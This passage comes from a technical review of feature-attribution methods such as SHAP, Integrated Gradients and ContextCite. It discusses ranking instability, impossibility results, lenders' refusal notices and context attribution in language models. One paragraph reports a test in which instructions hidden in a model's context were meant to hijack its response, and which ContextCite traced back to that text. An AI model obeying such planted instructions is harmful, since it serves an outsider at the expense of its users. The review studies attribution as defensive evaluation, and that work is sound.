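To verify an order, the procedure tests whether the top input beats all the others, then whether the second beats all those below it, and so on until a test fails. To verify only which inputs belong in the top k, it compares each input in the top k with each input outside it and skips comparisons within the top k.

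Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks trained on five datasets, explaining 30 cases from each and repeating every estimate 50 times. The error rates never exceeded the chosen limit. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 columns, the procedure typically verified only the top one or two ranks. For more than a quarter of the applicants, it could not verify even the top rank with a 5% error limit. In the best case it verified the top six.

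They also propose algorithms that keep sampling until the top k passes the test. One concentrates its samples on pairs whose order is uncertain and relevant to the top k. The required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the gap between two scores, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples. If two inputs are exactly tied, like b and c in the function f, sampling can't establish an order.

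A ranking that is significant in this sense is unlikely to change with further sampling from the same model, but it can still change after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares the effects of resampling and retraining on the tumour data. With one fixed network and a new random background sample of 50 records for each run of SHAP, 11% of the pairs had a flip rate above 10%. With 200 background records the figure was 4%, and across 20 different networks it was 87%. More computation can therefore remove most of the sampling error, but not the larger disagreement between models.

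### Different methods applied to one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They typically looked at the top five to ten inputs. All but one thought the scores were not comparable between methods, so they judged disagreement by the ranking of the inputs and the signs of the scores.

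Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that they also put in the same position. For the function f, occlusion gives the order b, c, a, d and Integrated Gradients gives a, b, c, d, with ties broken alphabetically. For k = 3, feature agreement is 1 because both methods have the same top three inputs, but rank agreement is 0 because none of those inputs has the same position in both orders.

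They compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, news text and photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples for the scores to stabilize, so sampling error can explain little of what they found.

One table came from COMPAS, a system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The table has only seven columns, and the study compared the top five. Two random sets of five columns would share 71% of their members on average, so high feature agreement is weak evidence. The pattern of disagreement is more informative. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad give rates and the other two give amounts, so much of the disagreement arises because the methods correctly measure different quantities,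 as with the function f.

On news text, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions, but the correlation between the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that included it. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. A match with intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible, and neither kind of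 reason involves testing the model.

The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they had run into the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, and five had no way to decide. The other two proposed measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more often. This would make the results somewhat less confusing for analysts, but two methods can agree on a wrong ranking, and the new training produces a different model.

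### Reasons for refusing credit

For US lenders, an unstable ranking can change the principal reasons they give in the notice to a refused applicant. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the notice must name specific inputs that the lender considered, but it need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. The CFPB amended Regulation B, the rule behind these notices, in 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on July 21, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal: removing the "effects test" for discrimination, narrowing the ban on discouraging applicants and restricting special-purpose credit programs.

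In May 2022 the CFPB reminded lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm, according to TruEra's *CFPB circular on black-box credit models*. This duty comes from the law and the regulation, so it does not depend on the CFPB's guidance.

*The Attribution Impossibility* simulates the effect of retraining on such notices. It uses 10,000 invented loan applications with three unrelated columns and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which of 25 models supplied it. The most common change was between salary and bonus. A notice can list several reasons, so some of these applicants might have seen the same reasons in a different order. The simulation was also designed to contain many similar columns, whereas the real LendingClub data had no unstable pairs.

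The preprint recommends DASH for these notices because the averaged top reason was stable for every applicant. But the CFPB's official interpretation requires a notice to give the actual reasons for the decision, and only one model made that decision. If the payslip model refused an applicant, a notice that cites payslips and tax records equally includes a record that played no part. She might spend weeks correcting her tax record and be refused again. The payslip reason is still true even if another model would have relied on tax records, but it is a poor guide to what a different lender would look at. "Income" is the better description for that purpose.

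Sampling error is harder to excuse, because a reason that changes when the lender reruns SHAP on the same model depends on the random sample. Lenders that use decision trees can avoid this error, since software can compute exact SHAP values for trees. Others can apply a test like Goldwasser and Hooker's before they send the notice. The lender still has to choose a method and baseline, and justify that choice by the purpose of the notice.

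In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, to examine commercial tools for this kind of work. They applied tools from seven companies and several open-source tools to credit models built for the study. According to FinRegLab, one check was whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same questions about the same model. Inconsistent answers would mean that the reasons a lender gives depend partly on which tool it uses, but consistent answers would be weaker evidence that the reasons are right, because the tools could share a method or a baseline. A more direct test is to correct the inputs named in a notice, then other sets of the same size, and compare the results on the lender's own model, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example.

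## What has been proved about Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Two lines of work prove limits on what can be concluded from scores like those of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, even when the model is fixed and the scores are exact. A score of +2 for a loan applicant's income does not imply that a slightly higher income would raise the model's output, and a score of 0 does not imply that income made no difference. Here an input matters if changing it, either slightly or to any other possible value, changes the model's output.

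### Two conditions on the scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies every attribution method that meets two conditions. One is the sum property. If the baseline is a set of examples, the average output over that set replaces the output at a single baseline.

The second condition is linearity. If the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, such as 3a + 5d, then each input must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Changing 5d to 50d therefore can't affect the score of a.

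Integrated Gradients meets both conditions. So does the common version of SHAP, which fills in absent inputs without regard to the known ones. Together, the conditions fix the scores of any model without interactions:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

where fⱼ is the part of the model that depends on input j. This formula uses the value of fⱼ at the applicant's own input and its values at the baseline. It doesn't use the slope of fⱼ near the applicant.

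### Same score, opposite behaviour

The table describes five models whose only input is income. Each is linear between the listed points. The applicant's income is 3, and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Score | If income rises slightly above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | Output rises |
| B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Output falls |
| C | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | −2 | Output rises |
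| D | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | No change |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small increase. Models A, C and E are identical between 2 and 4 but have scores of 2, −2 and 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "raising income raises the output" and "raising income lowers the output". The user has a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns the scores into an answer. Suppose the rule answers "raises" 70% of the time for a score of 2. A and B both have that score, so the rule is right 70% of the time for A and 30% of the time for B. Whatever percentage the rule uses, the two figures add up to 100%, the same total as for a coin toss.

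The theorem extends this to all the models the user might face. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right among the models for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is its lowest chance among those for which the second is true. For any method that meets the two conditions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and guessing without looking at the model already reaches 1.

If we add ten inputs to A and B that neither model uses, linearity and the sum property give all ten a score of zero in both models, so the rest of the list contains no clue either.

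The general proof works like the table. Given any model behaviour near the applicant and any score, it extends the function in straight lines outside that neighbourhood, with slopes chosen so that the output at the baseline produces that score.

### What the theorem covers

The construction needs part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood, because otherwise there is nowhere to tilt the line. When the baseline is the training data, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough. The input must also have a range of possible values, not just two.

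The theorem requires the class of models to include functions that bend in this way. Linear models can't, since a straight line with a score of 2 over a distance of 3 must have a slope of 2/3. Large enough ReLU networks can reproduce any function made of straight pieces, so the theorem applies to most neural networks that people use.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to three tasks:

- Local behaviour: does a very small change in the input affect the output noticeably?
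- Recourse: should the applicant raise or lower this input to get a better result?
- Spurious features: does the output respond at all when an input that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark pixel, changes within a given range?

The plain gradient succeeds at the first task, where Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail. At an income of 3, the gradient is +1 for A and −1 for B. It is not guaranteed to succeed for larger changes.

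The theorem limits what a user can infer from Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores, but both methods satisfy its two conditions. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. The scores can still be read as the effect of removing an input. For every model in the table, the score is exactly how far the output would fall if income were set to 0. The mistake is to read it as the effect of changing income slightly.

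### Whether ordinary networks behave like this

A worst-case theorem shows that bad pairs of models exist, but training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many such pairs. This is a weak answer, because an infinite set can still be a negligible share of all models.

Their average-case result, which is more relevant, concerns models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. If n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.36a − 1. For a = 1, the output is rising with a slope of 1, but the score is −0.64. The slope and score have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. Someone who ignored the model and always answered that the output falls would also be wrong 31% of the time.

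In general, they find that the sign is wrong for between a quarter and a half of these models. Their proof also assumes that the baseline averages zero, although the stated result omits this condition. With a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs would disagree only about 2% of the time.

They also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. To find the correct answers for recourse and spurious features, they took 20 examples from each dataset, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output. They then tried to recover those answers from the attribution scores, using 40 different cut-offs.

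SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every comparison. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images.

The recourse results partly reflect how the experiment used the scores, comparing each with a single cut-off whether the input was above or below its baseline. Suppose a model outputs income minus the average, and the baseline is the average. Income scores +1 for a person one unit above average and −1 for a person one unit below, although a raise would increase the output for both. The experiment's rule would get one of them wrong, but dividing each score by the input's difference from the baseline gives the correct slope of 1 for both.

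The same weakness may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each input's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No input can be below its minimum, so with that baseline the sign of the score depends only on the average slope. Even with this baseline, the results were often close to guessing.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against reading a positive score as advice to increase the input, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information about trained networks. The image results are harder to apply because they concern small changes to single pixels, and few people use a heat map to learn about one pixel. For images, the SHAP software also covered groups of pixels instead of scoring each pixel separately.

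### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. To check whether a model responds to a watermark, for example, a researcher can give the watermark pixels random values within a chosen range and see whether the output changes. If the model ignores the watermark, the output won't change, so the test can't give a false positive.

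The test can miss a response that occurs only for a few combinations of values. The chance of finding it depends on how steep the model can be. Let δ be the size of the range, ε the smallest change in output that counts, and L the largest change in output per unit of input. Any point where the output moves by ε is then surrounded by a region where it also moves, though by less. With p inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detection after n random trials as

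1 − (1 − (2ε / (Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each trial on a single input has a 40% chance of success, so five trials have a 92% chance of finding the response. With ten pixels, the chance per trial is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, and reaching a 90% chance of detection takes about 22,000 trials. With 20 pixels, it takes about 200 million.

The formula underestimates the number of runs if the response occurs at the edge of the range, where part of the surrounding region is cut off. If the response occurs only when all ten pixels are near their upper limits, the region is 1,024 times smaller and the same search needs about 22 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any search that relies only on queries, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

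Ruling out every possible response takes this much computation, but answering a narrower question takes much less. A lender who wants to know whether correcting one entry would reverse a refusal can correct it and run the model once. Comparing predictions with and without a watermark takes one extra run per picture.

### A yes-or-no input that cannot change the answer

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials as an example of a risky inference. The study concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measure of patient survival. Their theorem does not cover this case, because it requires inputs that can take a range of values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. However, scores can also mislead for yes-or-no inputs.

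Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input would make it insufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

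*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows the conflict with a four-row example. Its outputs can be read as yearly returns on a savings product. A fixed-rate account always earns 1%. A variable-rate account earns 1.5% if market rates rise and loses 0.5% if they don't.

| Fixed rate? | Did market rates rise? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 |
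| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

We want to explain the return of 1 in the last row. The fixed rate guarantees this return by itself, and no other minimal set of inputs does, so the fixed rate is relevant and the market is irrelevant.

SHAP assigns each set of known inputs a value, which is the average output over the rows that match those inputs. All four rows are equally likely here.

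| Known inputs | Matching returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, 1.5, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Fixed rate | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Market rise | 1.5, 1 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

We can learn the two facts in either order. If we learn about the fixed rate first, the average rises from 0.75 to 1, a change of +0.25. If we already know that the market rose, the average falls from 1.25 to 1, a change of −0.25. The two changes average to 0, so the fixed rate has a Shapley value of 0.

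If we learn about the market first, the average rises by 0.5, from 0.75 to 1.25. If we already know that the rate is fixed, learning about the market changes nothing. The average of these two changes is 0.25, so the market ranks above the rate, even though only the rate is relevant.

The ranking also fails a removal test. Switching the market input to "no" leaves the return at 1, while switching the fixed rate to "no" changes it to 1.5. The two inputs are independent, so both versions of SHAP give these scores.

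The scores instead divide the difference between this customer's return of 1% and the average of 0.75% among the inputs. The 0.25 reflects that news of a rising market is good for someone who doesn't yet know which account she has. But a customer who asks why she earned 1% would be misled if told that the market mattered and her fixed rate did not.

### How far the counterexamples reach

Huang and Marques-Silva searched for such conflicts among functions of three and four yes-or-no inputs. One function returns the second input if the first is "yes" and the third input if it is "no". When all three are "yes", the first input is relevant but scores 0. When only the second is "no", the third input is irrelevant but scores 1/8. The first two inputs then score −1/4 and −3/8, so the irrelevant input ranks first by signed score but last by absolute value.

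In some functions with four inputs, an irrelevant input has a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant input has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings occur in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs, but leaves open how common they are.

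Some of the examples are less convincing than the savings table. One in the 2026 paper averages the class labels 0, 1, 4 and 7 as if they were amounts, so renaming the classes would change the scores. But the same paper also describes a continuous function of two inputs, with limited steepness, for which the relevant input scores zero and the irrelevant input gets a nonzero score, so the problem isn't limited to arbitrary labels or sudden jumps.

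These results concern exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva also compared exact values with the output of the SHAP software on 3,200 cases from six small datasets. The software matched the exact values' ordering of every pair of inputs in only 3.5% of cases. These errors are separate from the problem with exact Shapley values, which would still give the fixed rate a score of 0.

### Corrected scores

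Shapley's formula averages the changes in a value function v but doesn't specify v. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, therefore blame the misleading results on SHAP's choice of v, the average output, rather than on the formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position. This argument comes from the group that produced the counterexamples, but Sarpong and Commey also say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods.

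The 2024 paper replaces the average with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the savings example, v is 1 for every set that contains the fixed rate and 0 for every other set. The fixed rate adds 1 in both orders and the market adds 0, so their corrected scores are 1 and 0. Political scientists use the same calculation to measure voting power by counting how often a voter turns a losing group into a winning one.

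Létoffé and colleagues prove that the corrected score is zero exactly when an input is irrelevant. This guarantee makes the scores harder to compute. Computing them is NP-hard even for some restricted logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be found quickly, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

A version that needs less computation sets v(S) to the share of matching cases that have the same prediction. On six small decision trees with 112 possible cases in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 cases, while this version never did. These trees came from earlier work on counterexamples, so the 43 cases are weak evidence about ordinary trees. This version has no guarantee, because it can still give misleading scores for models with yes-or-no outputs.

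For larger models, the 2026 paper describes software called nuSHAP, which estimates the corrected scores and checks sufficiency on a sample of inputs instead of every possible input. This makes the calculation practical, but the result depends on the sample. If the sample is the training data, a column with a different value in every row, such as an application number, counts as sufficient by itself, because no other row has the same value but a different prediction.

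Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring the agreement between their top five inputs from 0 to 1. The average score ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on iris, a table of flower measurements, so the paper's report of essentially no correlation overstates the disagreement. The comparison also can't show which method is better for a particular purpose, because the two measure different things.

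The corrected scores are limited as a ranking because they reflect whether the output can change but not by how much. If each input of the earlier function f = 3a + bc + 5d can vary over a range, the output is guaranteed to be exactly 7.5 only when all four inputs are fixed, so each gets a corrected score of 1/4. Yet removing b lowers the output by 4, eight times as much as removing d. Allowing small differences in the output would break some ties, but the ranking would then depend on how large a difference is allowed and on the range of each input.

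### Reading a high score or a zero

The two sets of proofs rule out different interpretations of the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues' models don't need interactions between inputs, and their scores correctly give the effect of moving an input to its baseline. The scores can be misleading only about other changes. In the savings example, the inputs interact, and changing the top-ranked input to any value has no effect on this customer's return.

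A large score does not guarantee that an input is relevant. If we multiply every return in the savings table by 100, the irrelevant input scores 25 and the relevant one still scores 0.

An input can get a score of zero because the model ignores it, because it equals its baseline, or because its effects cancel, as they did for the fixed rate. A cut-off for "unimportant" inputs can't distinguish these cases.

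If a model never uses an input, Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP give that input a score of exactly zero. A nonzero score, if computed exactly, therefore proves that the output depends on the input for some combination of values, though perhaps not for the case being explained. The other version of SHAP can give an unused input a nonzero score when inputs are correlated, as it did with body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality data.

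The user has to change the input and rerun the model to learn whether it affects this case. For the savings customer, two runs are enough to find that the fixed rate affects her return and the market doesn't. If two inputs are redundant, like a and b in max(a, b), the user also has to change them together.

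## Ranking the words and passages a language model used

Most methods for ranking the text that a language model used also change the input and rerun the model. The input is usually a question with some context, such as web pages or a company report, and the user wants to know which parts of the context led to the answer. In most of these tests, a part matters if removing it makes the model less likely to give the same answer.

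### What changes when the input is text

An image comes as a fixed grid of pixels, but the researcher has to choose how to divide a text. The units can be tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. Single words are the hardest to delete without changing the meaning of the rest. Removing "not" from "the film was not good" reverses the meaning, so the model's output then reflects a new statement as well as the missing information.

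Deleting whole sentences is safer but can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first sentence places John in Boston, the second places Charlie in New York, and in the third, "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

The output is also different. A classifier gives one probability per class, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens, each with a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

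log p(R | C, Q) = Σ log p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here R is the response, made of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, C is the context and Q is the question. The text version of occlusion, called leave-one-out, scores a passage cᵢ by how far this number falls without it:

sᵢ = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without cᵢ, Q)

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) computes this score with AttriBoT, a faster approximation of leave-one-out. A score of 0.69 means that removing the passage halves the probability of the response.

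The score applies to the exact words of the response. If removing a passage makes the model write "dates from 1932" instead of "opened in 1932", the passage gets a positive score even though the fact is the same.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests for explanations of text classifiers. Let r be the text that an explanation selects from the input x, and let m be the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then

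comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, because the model needs little else.

Suppose a user asks in which country the architect of Harlow Bridge was born, and the context has three sentences:

- A: Ana Ruiz designed Harlow Bridge.
- B: Ruiz was born in Chile.
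- C: Ruiz left Chile, the country of her birth, in 1921.

In this invented example, the model answers "Chile" with a probability of 0.90. The probability is the same if only B or only C is missing. Without A it is 0.60, because Chile is the only country in the text. If B and C are both missing, it is 0.05, whether or not A is there.

| Selected text | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
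| A | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| B | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |
| B and C | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |

The two tests prefer different pairs. Removing B and C does the most damage, but keeping A and B preserves the answer best.

Leave-one-out ranks sentence A first and gives B and C scores of zero, because either B or C can make up for the loss of the other. Yet removing both B and C lowers the probability by 0.85, while removing A lowers it by only 0.30. The same redundancy occurs in max(a, b), and it arises easily in documents that repeat information.

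To test a full ranking of words, DeYoung and colleagues compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, then average each measure over these cutoffs, much like the deletion curves for images. Comprehensiveness tests the top of the ranking. Sufficiency also tests the bottom, because it removes every token below the cutoff, but this is always at least half the text. Neither measures the effect of removing only the lowest-ranked tenth.

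Their 2019 results for classifiers of film reviews and of FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against a text, were as follows.

| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Input gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
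| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Attention scores are the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. On FEVER, ranking words by these scores did no better than ranking them at random. On the film reviews, the scores agreed better than LIME with the passages people had marked as evidence, which made them more plausible, though they were less faithful. LIME has some advantage in the tests because, like them, it deletes words.

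A model can also get a good score without a good ranking. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 on a dataset of medical trial reports without changing the classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it classifies. The same method raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65. Like an image classifier trained for its deletion score, a model could do this by lowering its confidence whenever words are missing.

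### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each sentence, or about 166 runs for the average Wikipedia article in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' datasets. Their method, ContextCite, typically uses 32 runs. In each run, it keeps or drops each sentence at random with equal probability and records the probability p that the model assigns to its original response. It converts each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and is therefore easier to fit with a linear model. As in LIME, the linear model predicts this number from which sentences were present, and its coefficients are the attribution scores. The fit uses Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

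Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives no extra weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, which helps when sentences are redundant. For Harlow Bridge, a fit to all eight possible sets of sentences, ignoring the penalty, scores B and C at 2.1 each and A at 1.3. The duplicates B and C now rank first, because each makes a difference in the half of the sets where the other is missing.

The problem returns when there are more copies. If B were the only sentence to give the birthplace, it would score 4.2. With two copies, each would score half of that. With four, each would score an eighth, because a copy matters only when the random draw has removed the other three. That is 0.5, well below A's 1.7. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few random removals to check how well the scores predict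 their effects.

The tests of ContextCite used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, small models from 2024, with up to 1,000 examples each from two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. The first measure was how far the log-probability of the model's response fell after the top one, three or five sentences were removed. The second, the linear datamodeling score, removes sentences at random several times and adds up the scores of those that remain each time. It then measures how closely the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the response's actual probabilities. Using 32 removals to estimate its scores, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention and similarity in meaning. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

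These tests mostly concern the top of the ranking. With 98 sentences and 32 removals, Lasso can give nonzero scores to at most 32 sentences, so at least two-thirds tie at zero. Each random removal drops about half the text, and the few influential sentences determine most of the result. Neither measure tests whether removing all the zero-scoring sentences together would leave the response unchanged.

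Cohen-Wang and colleagues came closer to such a check. They kept only the top-ranked sentences and asked the model to answer again, and its answers became more accurate on both datasets they tried. But they measured accuracy, not whether the model repeated its first answer.

In other tests, instructions hidden in the context were meant to hijack the response, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time. Some of the test sets had only about 20 examples. In one failure, the model refused to summarize an article about a town, and ContextCite gave the top rank to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the hidden text, so the ranking was probably right, although the test counted it as wrong.

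When the researchers used single words as units instead of sentences, the scores predicted the effects of removal less well. The researchers suggest that this is because a statement depends on more words than sentences, and words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

### Answers that follow from earlier text

ContextCite can explain one statement within a longer response, but it holds the earlier part of the response fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model writing that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The context supports the birth year, but the age follows from the model's previous sentence, so every source may get a low score for the age.

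This matters more for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose the model writes that Ruiz designed the bridge and was born in Chile, and then answers "Chile". Removing A, B and C from the context would hardly change the probability of that last word, because the birthplace is still in the model's reasoning, so all three sentences would score near zero. A user could instead attribute the earlier statements, or let the model write its reasoning again after each removal, though the new response may then use different words.

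### How often documents repeat a fact

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured redundancy in long documents with charts and tables. In one example, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and in the text on page 7 of a report, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A language model labelled the copies, and two people checked a sample. In the main test sample, 19.5% of questions depended on a fact with an exact copy outside the place the benchmark had marked as evidence. Among financial reports, including those in an earlier sample, the figure was 54%.

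They then covered parts of the pages and asked the questions again. Each input had six pages and contained at least one copy of the fact. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Marked place covered | All known copies covered | Marked place covered, no known copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 31 | 16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 31 | 20 |
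| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 53 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76 | 20 | 11 |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the marked place was covered but became wrong when every known copy was covered. For these questions, removing one place at a time hides the fact's importance, as it does for B and C.

The first two columns cover only 25 to 32 questions per model, which Yuan and colleagues selected because the copies were easy to locate. For InternVL3-8B and GPT-6.1 Sol, so many answers in the last column survived that the test didn't meet the study's standard for validity. In most of those cases, the fact was still visible somewhere. Missed copies make the effect of redundancy look smaller, so this flaw doesn't account for the result.

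Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on Qwen3-4B with 128 random removals. The marked text had an average rank of 2.7 when the fact appeared once and 13.0 when there were copies. With copies, it got about a third of the score. All the copies together got about as much as a single source would, so the method had divided the credit among them, as it does for Harlow Bridge.

Some benchmarks are likely to hide this failure. DocAttriBench finds the correct evidence for a question by covering one element of a page at a time, then filters out ambiguous cases. Of the questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with copies.

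Their remedy is to find the copies automatically and cover them together. For the three smaller models, this lowered survival from 76–86% to 32–38%. In a separate check, the detector still missed almost half of the pages with copies. Even a perfect detector could show only that the answer depends on the fact, not which copy the model read.

### Text from the context or from memory

A passage can also score zero because the model could give the answer from its training alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected ContextCite to reveal such cases by attributing the model's statement to no source. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested whether deletion scores can identify them.

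Researchers replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. If they changed 1932 to 1957, a model that answers 1957 is using the passages, and one that still answers 1932 is using its memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, at least 89% of those answers still cited a passage.

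Deletion scores barely separated the two groups. Abbas and colleagues measured the chance that a score correctly ranks a random pair of answers, one from each group, where guessing would give 0.5. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.61). Abbas and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy, because the model can often get the same value from another passage or from memory.

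*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* labels a passage as covered mainly by the model's memory if the passage has less than an equal share of the total positive leave-one-out score. That can be too much to conclude from a low score. For Harlow Bridge, A has the whole total, so the rule would give both B and C that label. But without them the model gives "Chile" a probability of only 0.05.

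A better signal in Abbas and colleagues' study, averaging 0.79, was how much the passages changed the model's uncertainty at the point where it writes the value. But this signal mainly detects whether the model can answer without the passages. Among the answers that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without them, the figure fell to 0.65.

A weakness of the substitution test is that its result depends on how false the new value looks. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the date was moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. The largest Qwen model's answers often included both values and an objection that the source seemed wrong. These tests also need token probabilities, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not provide, so the tests don't show how those models would do.

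### Tables written as text

Some researchers turn a table row into text and train a language model to classify it. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) did this in *TABSHAP* with an 8-billion-parameter model, writing rows in the form "age:50 workclass:private". Their method, TabSHAP, removes whole fields, because deleting only the "5" from "age:50" would change the age to 0.

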